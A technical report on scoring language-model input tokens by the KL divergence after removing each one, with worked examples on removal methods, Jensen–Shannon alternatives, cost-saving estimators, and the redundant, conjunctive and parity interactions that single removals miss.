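# Single-token KL-divergence attribution in language models and the interactions between tokens that it misses

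## Attribution, removal and faithfulness

Token attribution explains a language model's prediction by scoring how much each token, or piece of text, in the input mattered. One common method removes a single token, runs the model again and measures how far the prediction has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers use these scores to find the sentence behind an answer, look for bias and debug mistakes. A known weakness is that the scores can be exact individually but misdescribe the prompt when taken together, because removing one token at a time doesn't show what happens when two are missing.

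### From a prompt to a distribution over next tokens

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most current models, including GPT, Claude and Llama, are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from earlier tokens alone. The target token is the output token whose prediction someone wants to explain, and a context token is any earlier token that the model can use to predict it.

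The model first looks up an embedding for each context token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to a running vector, the residual stream (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

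Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

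A token's probability depends on every other token's logit because all tokens share the same softmax denominator. If a change to the prompt lowers only the logit of "the", from 0.9 to −0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 even though its own logit is unchanged.

The model writes text by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the context and repeating the computation. Every output position therefore has its own distribution and its own explanation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why attribution methods built for older encoder models, which need only one map of scores per input, work poorly on decoders.

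### Three questions behind one kind of score

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, the text generated from that input and a list of sources, and returns one score per source. The sources may be single tokens, sentences or paragraphs. A prompt of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 subsets that one could remove, and the model may respond differently to each, but an attribution over single tokens has only 20 scores. The meaning of those scores depends on the question the method was designed to answer.

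One question is what changes if this token goes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey that puts 26 explanation methods into one framework, write the answer as

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $D$ is the full set of inputs, $D \setminus \{i\}$ is the same set without input $i$, and $u$ is whatever quantity one cares about. If $u$ is the log-probability of an output token, $a_i$ is its log-probability drop. Removal here means taking away the token's information, by deleting it, masking it or replacing its embedding. The approach is cheap by the standards of the field, since it needs one extra run of the model per token, and the result is simply a measurement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues build it into their definition of influence: tokens influence a model if removing them would substantially affect what it generates.

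Another question is which parts of the input the model used. The Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, describes attribution as a whole in these terms and separates it from the question of how the model processed the input internally. Some methods study use by decomposing the computation. For example, because the residual stream is a sum, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) can split the logit of a predicted token into contributions from the individual input tokens. Even when information from a token flows into the prediction, the model may still make the same prediction without that token because another one supplies the same information.

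Then there is the accountant's question of how to share out the total effect. The standard answer is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. Start from an empty prompt, add the tokens one at a time, and note how much $u$ rises when token $i$ arrives. The average of that rise over all possible orders of arrival is the token's Shapley value, $\phi_i$. The shares always add up to the whole:

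$$\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i = u(D) - u(\varnothing)$$

The sum of single-removal scores can be far above or below the total. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of the summaries they compare. However, it takes a lot of computation, since an exact calculation generally requires every subset of tokens, and a token's Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing that token.

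### KL divergence

A log-probability drop follows one output token. To compare two whole distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over the same vocabulary, one can use the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

For each token $w$, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio $P(w)/Q(w)$, then averages these logarithms, weighted by $P$. In attribution, $P$ is usually the prediction with full context and $Q$ the prediction after a removal, the order Pramanik and colleagues use. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

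Take a vocabulary of two tokens, and let a removal turn the distribution (0.9, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9). Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.9\ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.758 \text{ nats.}$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree on every token. It can be arbitrarily large if $Q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $P$. The order of the arguments also matters, though the example above doesn't show this because its numbers are mirrored. The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, and in the opposite direction it is 0.511.

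### Faithfulness and agreement with people

An attribution can look right but be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process). Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the highlights would do better at their task, because the highlights look sensible only when the model is correct. But they could not learn from the highlights which words the model had relied on.

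Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should be kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Highlights that people mark as "correct" have a similar defect, since they record what a reader thinks the model should have relied on. Explanations are still commonly evaluated by their overlap with such highlights, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) correctly classes as a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

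Researchers cannot observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so they need a proxy for it. The usual proxy for attribution scores, which this report uses from here on, is the model's behaviour. Scores are faithful to the extent that they match what the model does when someone changes its input. This definition makes faithfulness testable, and a test must be able to fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) stresses this requirement and cites a case that violated it, in which some explanation methods produced the same output even after researchers had randomized the model's weights. Different proxies also rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

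Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. They prefer to evaluate how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

Reading a heat-map of token scores as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind existing work but do not endorse it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make it testable by adding up the scores of a set of sources and treating the sum as a prediction of the effect of removing the whole set. Single-removal scores are perfectly faithful to single removals, because they measure the effects of those removals, but they are not necessarily faithful to a joint removal, the removal of two or more context tokens at once.

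### Gradient and Hessian

Calculus gives a way to estimate the effects of changing an input without trying every change, and it also has a name for the part that belongs to two inputs jointly. Take a function of two variables,

$$f(x, y) = x^2 + 3xy,$$

at the point $x = 1$, $y = 1$, where its value is 4. The gradient lists how fast $f$ changes as each variable moves alone. Here it is $(2x + 3y,\; 3x)$, or $(5, 3)$ at this point. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which record how those rates themselves change:

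$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries, 2 and 0, concern each variable with itself. The off-diagonal entry, 3, is the rate at which the slope in $x$ changes as $y$ moves, and it appears twice because the relation is mutual. If $x$ moves by $a$ and $y$ by $b$, the change in $f$ is exactly

$$5a + 3b + a^2 + 3ab.$$

The first two terms come from the gradient, $a^2$ from the diagonal of the Hessian and $3ab$ from its off-diagonal part. Moving $x$ alone by 0.1 adds 0.51, and moving $y$ alone by 0.1 adds 0.30. Moving both adds 0.84, which is 0.03 more than the sum of the separate changes. The extra 0.03 is the term $3ab$, which is zero whenever either variable does not move, so moving one variable at a time cannot reveal it.

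In a language model, the function is the log-probability of the target token, and the variables are all the numbers in the context tokens' embeddings. The Hessian then divides into diagonal blocks, which each relate a token to itself, and off-diagonal blocks, which each relate two different tokens. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the full Hessian would have about 4.4 trillion entries, so methods that use it estimate parts of it and never write it out.

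For most functions, unlike this one, the gradient and Hessian give an approximation that is accurate only near the current input, and removing a token is a large step. Pramanik and colleagues show how gradients can mislead, using the function $\ln(1 + e^z)$. At $z = -10$ its slope is about 0.00005, which suggests that $z$ hardly matters, yet raising $z$ to 5 increases the function from almost 0 to 5.007. The second derivative at $z = -10$ is about as small, so a Hessian computed there would also miss the increase.

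### The same fact given twice

A simplified hypothetical example uses the prompt "Mira lives in Bergen. Her train ticket is for Oslo. Her hotel booking is for Oslo. The city Mira will visit tomorrow is". The model chooses between only two tokens and gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 and "Bergen" 0.1. Removing either the ticket sentence or the hotel sentence leaves the distribution at (0.9, 0.1), because the other sentence still names Oslo. Removing both leaves Bergen as the only city in the prompt, and the distribution becomes (0.1, 0.9).

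Removing either the ticket sentence or the hotel sentence alone gives a KL score of 0, but removing both gives a score of 1.758 nats. The sum of the individual scores therefore misses the entire effect. Single-token scores have the same problem, since deleting one "Oslo" leaves the other in place.

Each zero correctly measures what changes when that sentence alone is removed. The zeros are nearly useless for working out which sentences the model used, because they fit a model that uses only the ticket sentence, only the hotel sentence, or both. The Shapley value, which divides the total between the sentences, would give each one half of the 1.758 nats, or 0.879.

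Philosophers call this form of redundancy overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller studies the internal components of neural networks, such as neurons and attention heads, and notes two limits to the analogy. When several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so that removing any one of them changes the output somewhat, and as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated the pure simultaneous case inside a large language model. It is much easier to create redundancy in a prompt by repeating a fact, but the exact zeros in Mira's case are also an idealization. A second mention of Oslo may well make a real model a little more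 confident, in which case each sentence would get a small score instead of zero.

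## How a single-removal KL score is computed and what it measures

A single-removal KL score compares the model's predictions for one position with and without a particular context token. The procedure for a prompt of $n$ tokens is:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record $P$, the distribution over the next token.
2. Remove token $i$, run the model again and record the new distribution, $P_{-i}$.
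3. Compute the score $s_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{-i})$.
4. Put token $i$ back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next token.

Pramanik and colleagues use this quantity as the information term of HETA, which combines it with measures of curvature and attention flow. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical example, "The capital of Norway is", and a model with only three possible next tokens.

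| Removed token | Oslo | Bergen | Paris | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| "The" | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| "capital" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.227 |
| "Norway" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.563 |

The same steps work for sentences or documents. The steps don't specify what "remove" means, which divergence to use, or how much of the output to compare, and each of these choices can change the ranking of the tokens.

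Many removal methods don't use a divergence. The documentation for Captum, a standard attribution library, lists the log-probability of the output (the default) and its probability as the available targets (*LLM Attribution Classes*).

### Ways to take a token away

The most literal way to remove a token is to delete it, which shortens the prompt and moves every later token forward by one place. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) deletes whole sentences from documents retrieved to answer a question.

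Other methods keep the token's position and replace its embedding. Pramanik and colleagues list three replacements: a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and a learned placeholder. All three erase the token's identity and leave the rest of the prompt where it was, but none is the embedding of an ordinary word.

One can also substitute a real token. This keeps the input more natural, but the score then depends on the substitute. Replacing "Norway" with "Sweden" tests something different from replacing it with "cheese". Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing one substitute by averaging over all of them:

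$$P_{-i}(r) = \sum_{v} P(r \mid x_i = v, \text{rest})\; P(x_i = v \mid \text{rest})$$

Here $r$ is the response, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and "rest" is the prompt without token $i$. The second factor is the model's probability that $v$ would fill the gap. A decoder predicts only forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute this probability from next-token predictions. Their score is the drop in the response's log-probability, but the same kind of removal could be used in a KL score.

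Computing the full sum requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Li and colleagues give a vocabulary size of 152,000 tokens for one of their models, so even a five-token prompt would take 760,000 runs.

Averaging also gives removal a narrower meaning. If the rest of the prompt implies the missing token with 95% probability, then 95% of the weight in the average falls on the original prompt, and the score will usually be small. The score therefore reflects what the token adds to the rest of the prompt. (Averaging the KL version over the token's possible values gives the conditional mutual information between the token and the prediction.)

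The last option is to leave the token in place and stop other positions from attending to it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does this gradually. In every attention head of every layer, it multiplies the token's attention weight by $1 - w$ and rescales the weights so they still sum to one. At $w = 0$ the token works normally, and at $w = 1$ no position can attend to it.

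Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, block attention to whole sentences to map how the steps in a model's written reasoning depend on each other. They used 20 chains of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences, that a 14-billion-parameter model had written for ten hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they:

- blocked all attention to it from later tokens;
- computed the KL divergence between the blocked and normal predictions at every later token;
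- averaged the logarithms of these divergences within each later sentence.

A single run with one sentence blocked measures that sentence's effect on every later sentence. The sentences in between keep their wording, so a blocked result is still available to the model if one of them repeats it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of direct effects. The number for each pair of sentences is the effect of the earlier one on the later one, not an interaction between them. Measuring an interaction would require removing two sentences together.

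### The model's reaction to the gap

Removal can create an input unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "is" from "The capital of Norway is" leaves "The capital of Norway", and a model with a full vocabulary may well predict "is" next. The probability of "Oslo" then falls sharply and the KL score is very large, even though "is" carries no information about which city is the capital. Replacing the embedding of "is" with zeros would keep the position, but the model would then have to continue from a vector that never appeared in training.

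The score therefore mixes the loss of the token's information with the model's reaction to a damaged prompt. Pramanik and colleagues report that when they use the KL term alone, rare but inconsequential tokens dominate the ranking. They attribute this to the term tracking surprise, and say that rarity is not the same as causal importance. Their finding is consistent with the model reacting to the missing token, but their experiment doesn't measure how much of each score comes from that reaction.

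Bogdan and colleagues state that their method assumes that blocking attention does not cause problematic behaviour of this kind. To check, they compared it with resampling, in which the model writes a new sentence in place of the original one and then continues to a final answer. The model writes all of this text, so there is no artificial gap. The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. However, a correlation of 0.20 is too weak to rule out a large contribution from the gap.

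Their study also shows that a sentence's measured effect can depend on what "without the sentence" means. In one test, they made the model answer immediately, 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Sentences containing calculations had the largest effects. In another test, they ran 100 continuations with the original sentence and 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh, counting only replacements with a different meaning. In this test, plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as decisions to go back and check, mattered more than calculations. This is probably because the model can redo a missing calculation, whereas a different plan changes what it does next.

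### An average of log-probability drops

The KL score has a simple relationship to the log-probability drop. For any possible next token $w$, the drop after removing token $i$ is

$$\Delta_i(w) = \ln P(w) - \ln P_{-i}(w).$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the definition of the KL divergence becomes

$$s_i = \sum_w P(w) \ln\frac{P(w)}{P_{-i}(w)} = \sum_w P(w)\,\Delta_i(w).$$

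The score is the average drop in log-probability over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the example above, removing "capital" lowers the log-probability of "Oslo" by 0.405 and raises those of "Bergen" and "Paris" by 1.322 and 1.609. The weighted average drop is $0.365 - 0.106 - 0.032 = 0.227$.

Individual drops can be negative, but this average cannot. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, which gives

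$$-s_i = \sum_w P(w) \ln\frac{P_{-i}(w)}{P(w)} \;\le\; \ln \sum_w P(w)\,\frac{P_{-i}(w)}{P(w)} = \ln 1 = 0.$$

The score therefore doesn't show whether a token helped or hurt the target. Suppose the model gives "Oslo" and "Bergen" a probability of 0.5 each. Removing one token changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and removing another changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. Both tokens score 0.223 nats, but if the target is "Oslo", the first token was lowering its probability and the second was raising it. The log-probability drop for "Oslo" distinguishes the two tokens, since it is −0.470 for the first and 0.916 for the second.

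The KL score also doesn't depend on which token the model samples. If the model samples "Bergen" instead of "Oslo", every KL score at that position stays the same. The sampled token's drop counts toward the average only in proportion to its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.05 gets 5% of the weight.

As a result, the score can be large even when the target's probability stays the same. Suppose a removal changes the probabilities of "Oslo", "Bergen" and "Paris" from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.50, 0.01, 0.49). "Oslo" remains the top answer with the same probability, so its log-probability drop is zero. Yet the KL score is 1.868 nats, which is more than the 1.758 nats for removing both sentences in Mira's example, where the answer changed from "Oslo" to "Bergen". The score correctly reflects a large change in the distribution, since the second most likely answer has changed from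 "Bergen" to "Paris". But the log-probability drop is more useful for explaining why the model wrote "Oslo".

### Direction and the Jensen–Shannon alternative

Reversing the order of the two distributions changes the weights in the average and can change which token has the highest score. In the next example, the full prompt gives "Oslo" and "Bergen" probabilities of 0.495 each and "Paris" a probability of 0.01.

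| Removal | Oslo | Bergen | Paris | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{-i})$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{-i} \,\|\, P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.593 | 0.630 |
| Token B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.856 | 2.094 |

In the usual direction, token A scores higher, because removing it takes "Bergen" from likely to almost impossible. In the reverse direction, token B scores higher, because removing it takes "Paris" from nearly impossible to most likely. Bogdan and colleagues use the reverse direction in their resampling test, so its values are not comparable with single-removal KL scores in the usual direction.

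The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) treats both distributions alike by comparing each with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P_{-i})$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{-i} \,\|\, M).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is never more than $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats (one bit). Li and colleagues chose it for their method, ARC-JSD, because the KL divergence has no such limit. This limit also makes JSD worse at separating large effects. The reversal in Mira's example, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), has a JSD of 0.368. A sharper reversal, from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.001, 0.999), has almost four times the KL divergence, at 6.893 nats, but less than twice the JSD, at 0.685. Unlike the KL divergence, JSD is not an average of log-probability drops under $P$.

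### From one token to a whole answer

ARC-JSD scores retrieved sentences by their effect on a complete answer. The model first writes an answer using all the sentences. Li and colleagues then delete one sentence, feed the model the same answer, and measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its new and original predictions at each position in the answer. The sentence's score is the sum of these divergences. Each deletion needs only one forward pass because a decoder produces predictions for all the positions at once.

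When asked "How many wings does a mosquito have?", the model answered "A mosquito has two wings." The method picked out a sentence that mentions a pair of wings, and the token "two" contributed the most to that sentence's score.

A divergence between the distributions over complete answers would average such a sum over every answer the model might have written, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. The fixed-answer version uses only one answer, so it can miss a sentence whose main effect would have been to steer the model towards a different answer from the first word onwards, if that effect doesn't show up along the answer actually written.

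Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on three question-answering datasets, using four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marks as evidence, and reported an average improvement of about 10.7% over earlier methods. In a comparison on one dataset, JSD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than KL and three other distance measures. These results support using JSD to find the sentence a person would cite. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. However, Li and colleagues also reported that deleting the top-scoring sentence reduces the likelihood of the answer the most.

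Under one proposed rule, if no sentence scores at least 0.02 bits, roughly the median noise level, the system should report that it used no passage instead of naming the highest-scoring sentence. This is reasonable when only one sentence is relevant, but two sentences that state the same fact could both score below the threshold.

### When only the text is available

KL and JSD both need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services and some local programs don't provide. Without them, one has to compare the texts the model writes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) work out what such a comparison can show about the KL divergence. The ProvenAI system audits answers based on retrieved documents. It defines a document's influence as the KL divergence after the document is removed, but its software gave no access to token probabilities.

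Their proof concerns a model that always writes its most likely token and gives that token a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. Suppose that removing a document changes the answer, and consider the first token that differs. With the document, the original token had a probability of at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Without the document, another token is at least as likely, so the original can have at most one half. Its probability has therefore fallen by at least $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the KL divergence in terms of differences in probability, then gives

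$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ge 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon\right)^2.$$

If a model is 90% confident and its answer changes, the KL divergence at that token is at least 0.32 nats. This lower bound approaches 0.5 nats as confidence approaches certainty. A changed answer implies a positive divergence at any confidence level, because identical distributions would have led to the same token, so what the proof adds is the minimum size.

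The reverse does not hold, so an unchanged answer is not evidence that a document had no influence. Faizan and Alharthi's counterexample is a removal that changes the token probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). The top token is the same, so the written answer doesn't change, but the divergence is positive. They give its value as 0.092 nats, but the correct value is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.226$ nats. This arithmetic error doesn't affect their argument.

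In practice, ProvenAI scores a document by how much removing it changes the answer's wording (80% of the score) and the list of citations (20%). In the one detailed example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, citing two of the ten retrieved documents. ProvenAI labelled one cited document as weak and seven uncited ones as influential.

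The scores in the example are weak evidence about influence. They averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest of the ten must have been about 0.65 or more. Nearly every removal seems to have almost completely reworded the answer, and the labels depend on small differences between very high scores. Faizan and Alharthi switched the removals off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions because ten documents require 11 passes per question.

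Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with variation in wording more carefully. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), also needs only the model's text. It uses neither KL nor removal in the strict sense:

- It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space.
- It samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one.
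- It converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and compares the two groups using the energy distance, which is large when answers differ more between the groups than within them.
- It averages the result over several neighbours and adds a significance test.

Because the comparison is based on meaning, two answers that give the same advice in different words count as similar. Sampling many answers also keeps ordinary randomness from being mistaken for an effect. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a request for legal advice, where high sensitivity to a person's name would be a reason to investigate further. They offer examples and tests of their design choices but no benchmark comparison with other methods, arguing that the task is new.

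DBSA measures sensitivity to a small change, which can differ a lot from the effect of removal. Replacing "large" with "big" leaves nearly all the information in place, so a low score doesn't mean removing the word would have little effect. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. With 20 tokens, three neighbours for each and ten answers per prompt, the model has to generate 610 answers.

### The cost of n + 1 passes

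When probabilities are available, computing an exact set of single-removal scores takes $n + 1$ passes, or 2,001 for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel. A decoder's computation at one position never depends on later tokens, so everything computed before the removed token can be reused, which saves about half the work on average. Scoring larger units, such as sentences, saves much more. The chains of reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 4,208 tokens but only 144 sentences.

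Liaw and colleagues show that, under one assumption, the number of passes need not grow with the length of the prompt at all. They give each token its own setting $w_i$, from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and write the measured quantity, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function $\phi$ of all the settings. A Taylor expansion around the full prompt gives the value after removing token $i$:

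$$\phi(\text{without } i) = \phi(\text{full}) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds the first derivatives for all tokens in one pass. The second derivatives are the diagonal entries of a matrix $H$, the Hessian of $\phi$ with respect to the settings. Computing each entry separately would defeat the purpose, so the method estimates them all together. It draws a random number $g_j$ for each token, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes the product $Hg$ in one extended pass. Multiplying entry $i$ by $g_i$ gives

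$$g_i (Hg)_i = H_{ii}\, g_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}\, g_i g_j.$$

On average, $g_i^2$ is 1 and $g_i g_j$ is 0, so the result averages to $H_{ii}$. The off-diagonal entries $H_{ij}$, which concern pairs of tokens, add noise to this estimate. The full algorithm uses complex random numbers to extend the same idea to higher derivatives. It discards extreme estimates before averaging, and directly removes the few tokens whose estimates appear noisiest.

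The algorithm assumes that the terms of the Taylor expansion shrink quickly enough as their order rises, a property Liaw and colleagues call stability. It then needs on the order of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ calls to the model, or $n$ if that is smaller, to estimate every single-removal value with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more compute than an ordinary pass because it computes several orders of derivatives.

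Liaw and colleagues describe their small experiment as a proof of concept. They gave a one-billion-parameter model 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. They removed that passage directly and estimated the effects of the other 11. The Taylor terms shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. The estimates also varied less than those of an earlier sketching method with the same number of sketches. They note that with only 12 passages, removing each one directly may well be faster.

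They tested the method on the log-probability of an answer. The KL score would be harder to estimate. It is zero for the full prompt and can't go below zero, so the full prompt is a minimum and all the first derivatives there are zero. The first-order terms of the expansion, which backpropagation gives exactly, would contribute nothing, and the whole estimate would have to come from the noisier higher-order terms.

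## Joint effects that single removals miss

Tokens can have the same single-removal scores but very different joint effects, as three small examples show. In each, the model chooses between two words and gives the top one a probability of 0.9. A removal either changes nothing, for a KL score of 0, or swaps the two probabilities, for a score of 1.758 nats.

### Redundancy, conjunction and parity

In Mira's prompt, the sentences about her ticket and her hotel booking are redundant because both name Oslo. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both changes the prediction to Bergen.

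When a prediction depends on two facts together, removing either one can change it as much as removing both. Suppose a model completes the prompt "The safe opens only if Ada and Ben both turn their keys. Ada turned her key. Ben turned his key. The safe is now" with "open" at a probability of 0.9 and "shut" at 0.1. Removing either "Ada turned her key" or "Ben turned his key" raises the probability of "shut" to 0.9. Removing both has no further effect, because one missing key already keeps the safe shut.

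In the third case, parity, the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even: "The lamp was off. Ada pressed the switch once. Then Ben pressed the switch once. The lamp is now". The model gives "off" a probability of 0.9. Removing either press changes the answer to "on", but removing both returns the prediction to "off" at 0.9, because nobody has touched the lamp.

| Case | First removed | Second removed | Sum | Both removed | Interaction |
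|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (ticket, hotel) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.758 | +1.758 |
| Conjunction (two keys) | 1.758 | 1.758 | 3.516 | 1.758 | −1.758 |
| Parity (two presses) | 1.758 | 1.758 | 3.516 | 0 | −3.516 |

The last column is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. The keys and the switch presses have identical single scores, so you can't tell from those scores whether a joint removal would destroy the prediction or restore it. The ticket and the hotel booking have the same scores as two irrelevant sentences about Mira's suitcase. Deleting every sentence with a score of zero from the prompt about Mira would remove both mentions of Oslo and change the answer.

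Using the log-probability drop instead of the KL divergence doesn't help, because both scores follow the same pattern. The drop for the top word is 2.197 wherever the KL score is 1.758, and zero wherever the KL score is zero.

Parity also occurs within a single phrase. Deleting either "not" or "un" from "The gate is not unlocked" reverses the meaning, but deleting both gives "The gate is locked", which means the same as the original.

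### What a single removal measures on average

Information theory gives a more general account of what single removals miss. The account is exact when a token is removed by averaging over its possible values, as Shilpika and colleagues do. Covert and colleagues prove that only this kind of removal obeys the laws of probability for the true distribution of inputs. Replacing a token with a fixed default value is consistent only with an artificial distribution in which the token always has that value.

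Let $X$ be a context token, $R$ the rest of the prompt and $T$ the next token. The conditional mutual information $I(X;T \mid R)$ measures how much $X$ tells one about $T$ when $R$ is already known:

$$I(X;T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(T \mid X, R)}{P(T \mid R)}\right]$$

The average runs over both prompts and next tokens. For any one prompt, averaging over the next tokens alone gives the KL divergence between the predictions with and without $X$, which is the single-removal score. Averaging over prompts then gives

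$$I(X;T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{X,R}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T \mid X,R)\,\|\,P(T \mid R)\big)\right].$$

Conditional mutual information is therefore the expected single-removal KL score. To see what it leaves out, it helps to split the information that two sources carry about a target into parts, as Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed. For sources $X$ and $Y$ there are four:

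- unique information, which only $X$ supplies, and another unique part that only $Y$ supplies;
- redundant information, which either source supplies by itself;
- synergistic information, which only the two together supply.

Williams and Beer illustrate redundancy with two copies of the target. For synergy they use the exclusive-or function, the same rule the lamp follows, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. If the bits are random, knowing one doesn't help predict the result, but the two together determine it.

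With the rest of the prompt held fixed, the parts add up as follows:

$$I(Y;T) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}_Y$$

$$I(X,Y;T) = \text{Red} + \text{Uni}_X + \text{Uni}_Y + \text{Syn}$$

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the information that $X$ adds once $Y$ is known:

$$I(X;T \mid Y) = \text{Uni}_X + \text{Syn}$$

The redundant part cancels, because $Y$ already supplies it. The expected score for $X$ therefore contains no redundant information at all. Synergy, however, appears in full in the score for $X$ and again in the score for $Y$, so adding the scores counts it twice. Subtracting both from the joint effect gives the average interaction:

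$$I(X,Y;T) - I(X;T \mid Y) - I(Y;T \mid X) = \text{Red} - \text{Syn}$$

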